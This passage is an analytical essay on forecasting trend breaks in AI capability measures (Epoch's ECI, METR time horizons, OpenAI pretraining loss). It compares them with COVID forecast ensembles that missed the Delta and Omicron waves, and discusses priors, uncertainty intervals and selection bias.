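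Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures. Two separate lines described these three best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several smooth curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single line was best for the fourth measure, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

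Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single observation changed which curve ranked first. This tests how much the result depends on individual models, but the group calls the check approximate and says it does not give rigorous confidence intervals.

Published estimates of the change in slope vary with the measure and the comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

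| Series | Comparison | Date | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score so far | After the break against before | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| ECI | Reasoning models against others | September 2024 | 2.3 |
| METR time horizon | After the break against before | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | After the break against before | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The first and third rows come from Epoch AI's analysis of when progress sped up. The second is based on its estimate that the best reasoning models gain 14 index points a year and non-reasoning models gain 6 (Epoch AI).

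Even the number of breaks is uncertain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. On this account, each company had one break, but the series of best scores follows whichever company is ahead, so it can appear to have two. An analyst estimating how often breaks occur would then get a different answer from one company's scores than from the best scores overall.

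The shape of a break is also hard to determine. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the points quite well. Two descriptions can fit the same points almost equally well and still give very different forecasts, because a jump raises later forecasts by a fixed amount while a steeper slope raises them more each year.

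### A few points and the prior chance of a break

The first few points after a break reveal little about the new slope. The first four reasoning models to set records in Epoch AI's series had ECI scores of 136.6, 142.7, 144.6 and 147.1, between September 2024 and April 2025. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by 15.6 points a year, close to the later estimate of 14. But the usual 90% confidence interval for that slope runs from about 7 to 24, and the 95% interval runs from 3 to 28, which includes the old rate of 6. Even these intervals assume independent errors around a straight line, and they don't account for someone having chosen the starting date after seeing the series speed up.

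More precise measurements would narrow the interval for the slope so far, but they would not show how long the slope will last. The loss figures to date would look the same whether OpenAI's catch-up ended yesterday or the faster decline is permanent. The data therefore cannot change the odds between these two explanations, so the forecaster's prior belief determines their weights.

The table applies this to the loss data. It assumes that the faster decline has lasted three quarters and has a constant chance of ending at the start of each later quarter. Once it ends, the slope returns to 0.022 a year for good. The second column gives the probability that the faster decline would have lasted three quarters.

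| Chance of ending each quarter | Lasts the first three quarters | Lasts another four quarters | Expected fall in loss over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 81% | 0.140 |
| 20% | 51% | 41% | 0.101 |
| 50% | 13% | 6% | 0.053 |

The expected fall is more than 2.5 times as large in the first row as in the last. Three quarters without another break favour a 5% chance over a 20% chance by only 1.7 to 1, so a forecaster who started with either belief could reasonably keep it. If every regime had the same chance of ending, the four slow years before 2026 would be strong evidence against a 50% chance. But they are much weaker evidence about a catch-up phase, which may be short by nature.

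With a 20% chance of a break each quarter, the loss falls by 0.101 on average over the year, but it falls by 0.156 if the fast decline lasts all year and by 0.022 if it ends at once. A forecaster who reports only the average leaves out this uncertainty, which a mixture would include.

The assumption that the slope returns to its old value is another guess. Pesaran and colleagues' model uses how much past regimes differed to estimate where a new regime might lead, but two slopes give almost no information about that variation. A forecaster could use evidence from other technologies or AI measures, though choosing comparable ones also requires judgement.

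### Few breaks and no comparison group

The Hub has many forecasts, but they cover only a few national waves. If the forecasts for fifty states all miss the start of the Omicron wave in the same week, those misses come from a single break. The AI evidence also covers only a few breaks, and the number depends on the series.

Neither example has a comparison group that went through the same period without a break, so it is hard to know how much of the weighted ensembles' trouble forecasting cases came from the Delta and Omicron waves. LNQ-ens1, the team whose forecasts had helped them most, left the Hub in June 2021, just before Delta, so the weighted ensemble might have done worse that summer even without the Delta wave. In Europe, about half the models covered only a few countries, so in many places the weighted ensembles had few forecasts to combine.

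Selecting cases because a break occurred also favours forecasters who always expect change. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only turning points may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, even when none occur. The Hub reduces this problem because it also kept forecasts from quiet weeks. The AI evidence is more vulnerable to this bias. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who predicted a sharp acceleration in loss every year would have been wrong throughout, but would look far-sighted in a test that began in 2026.
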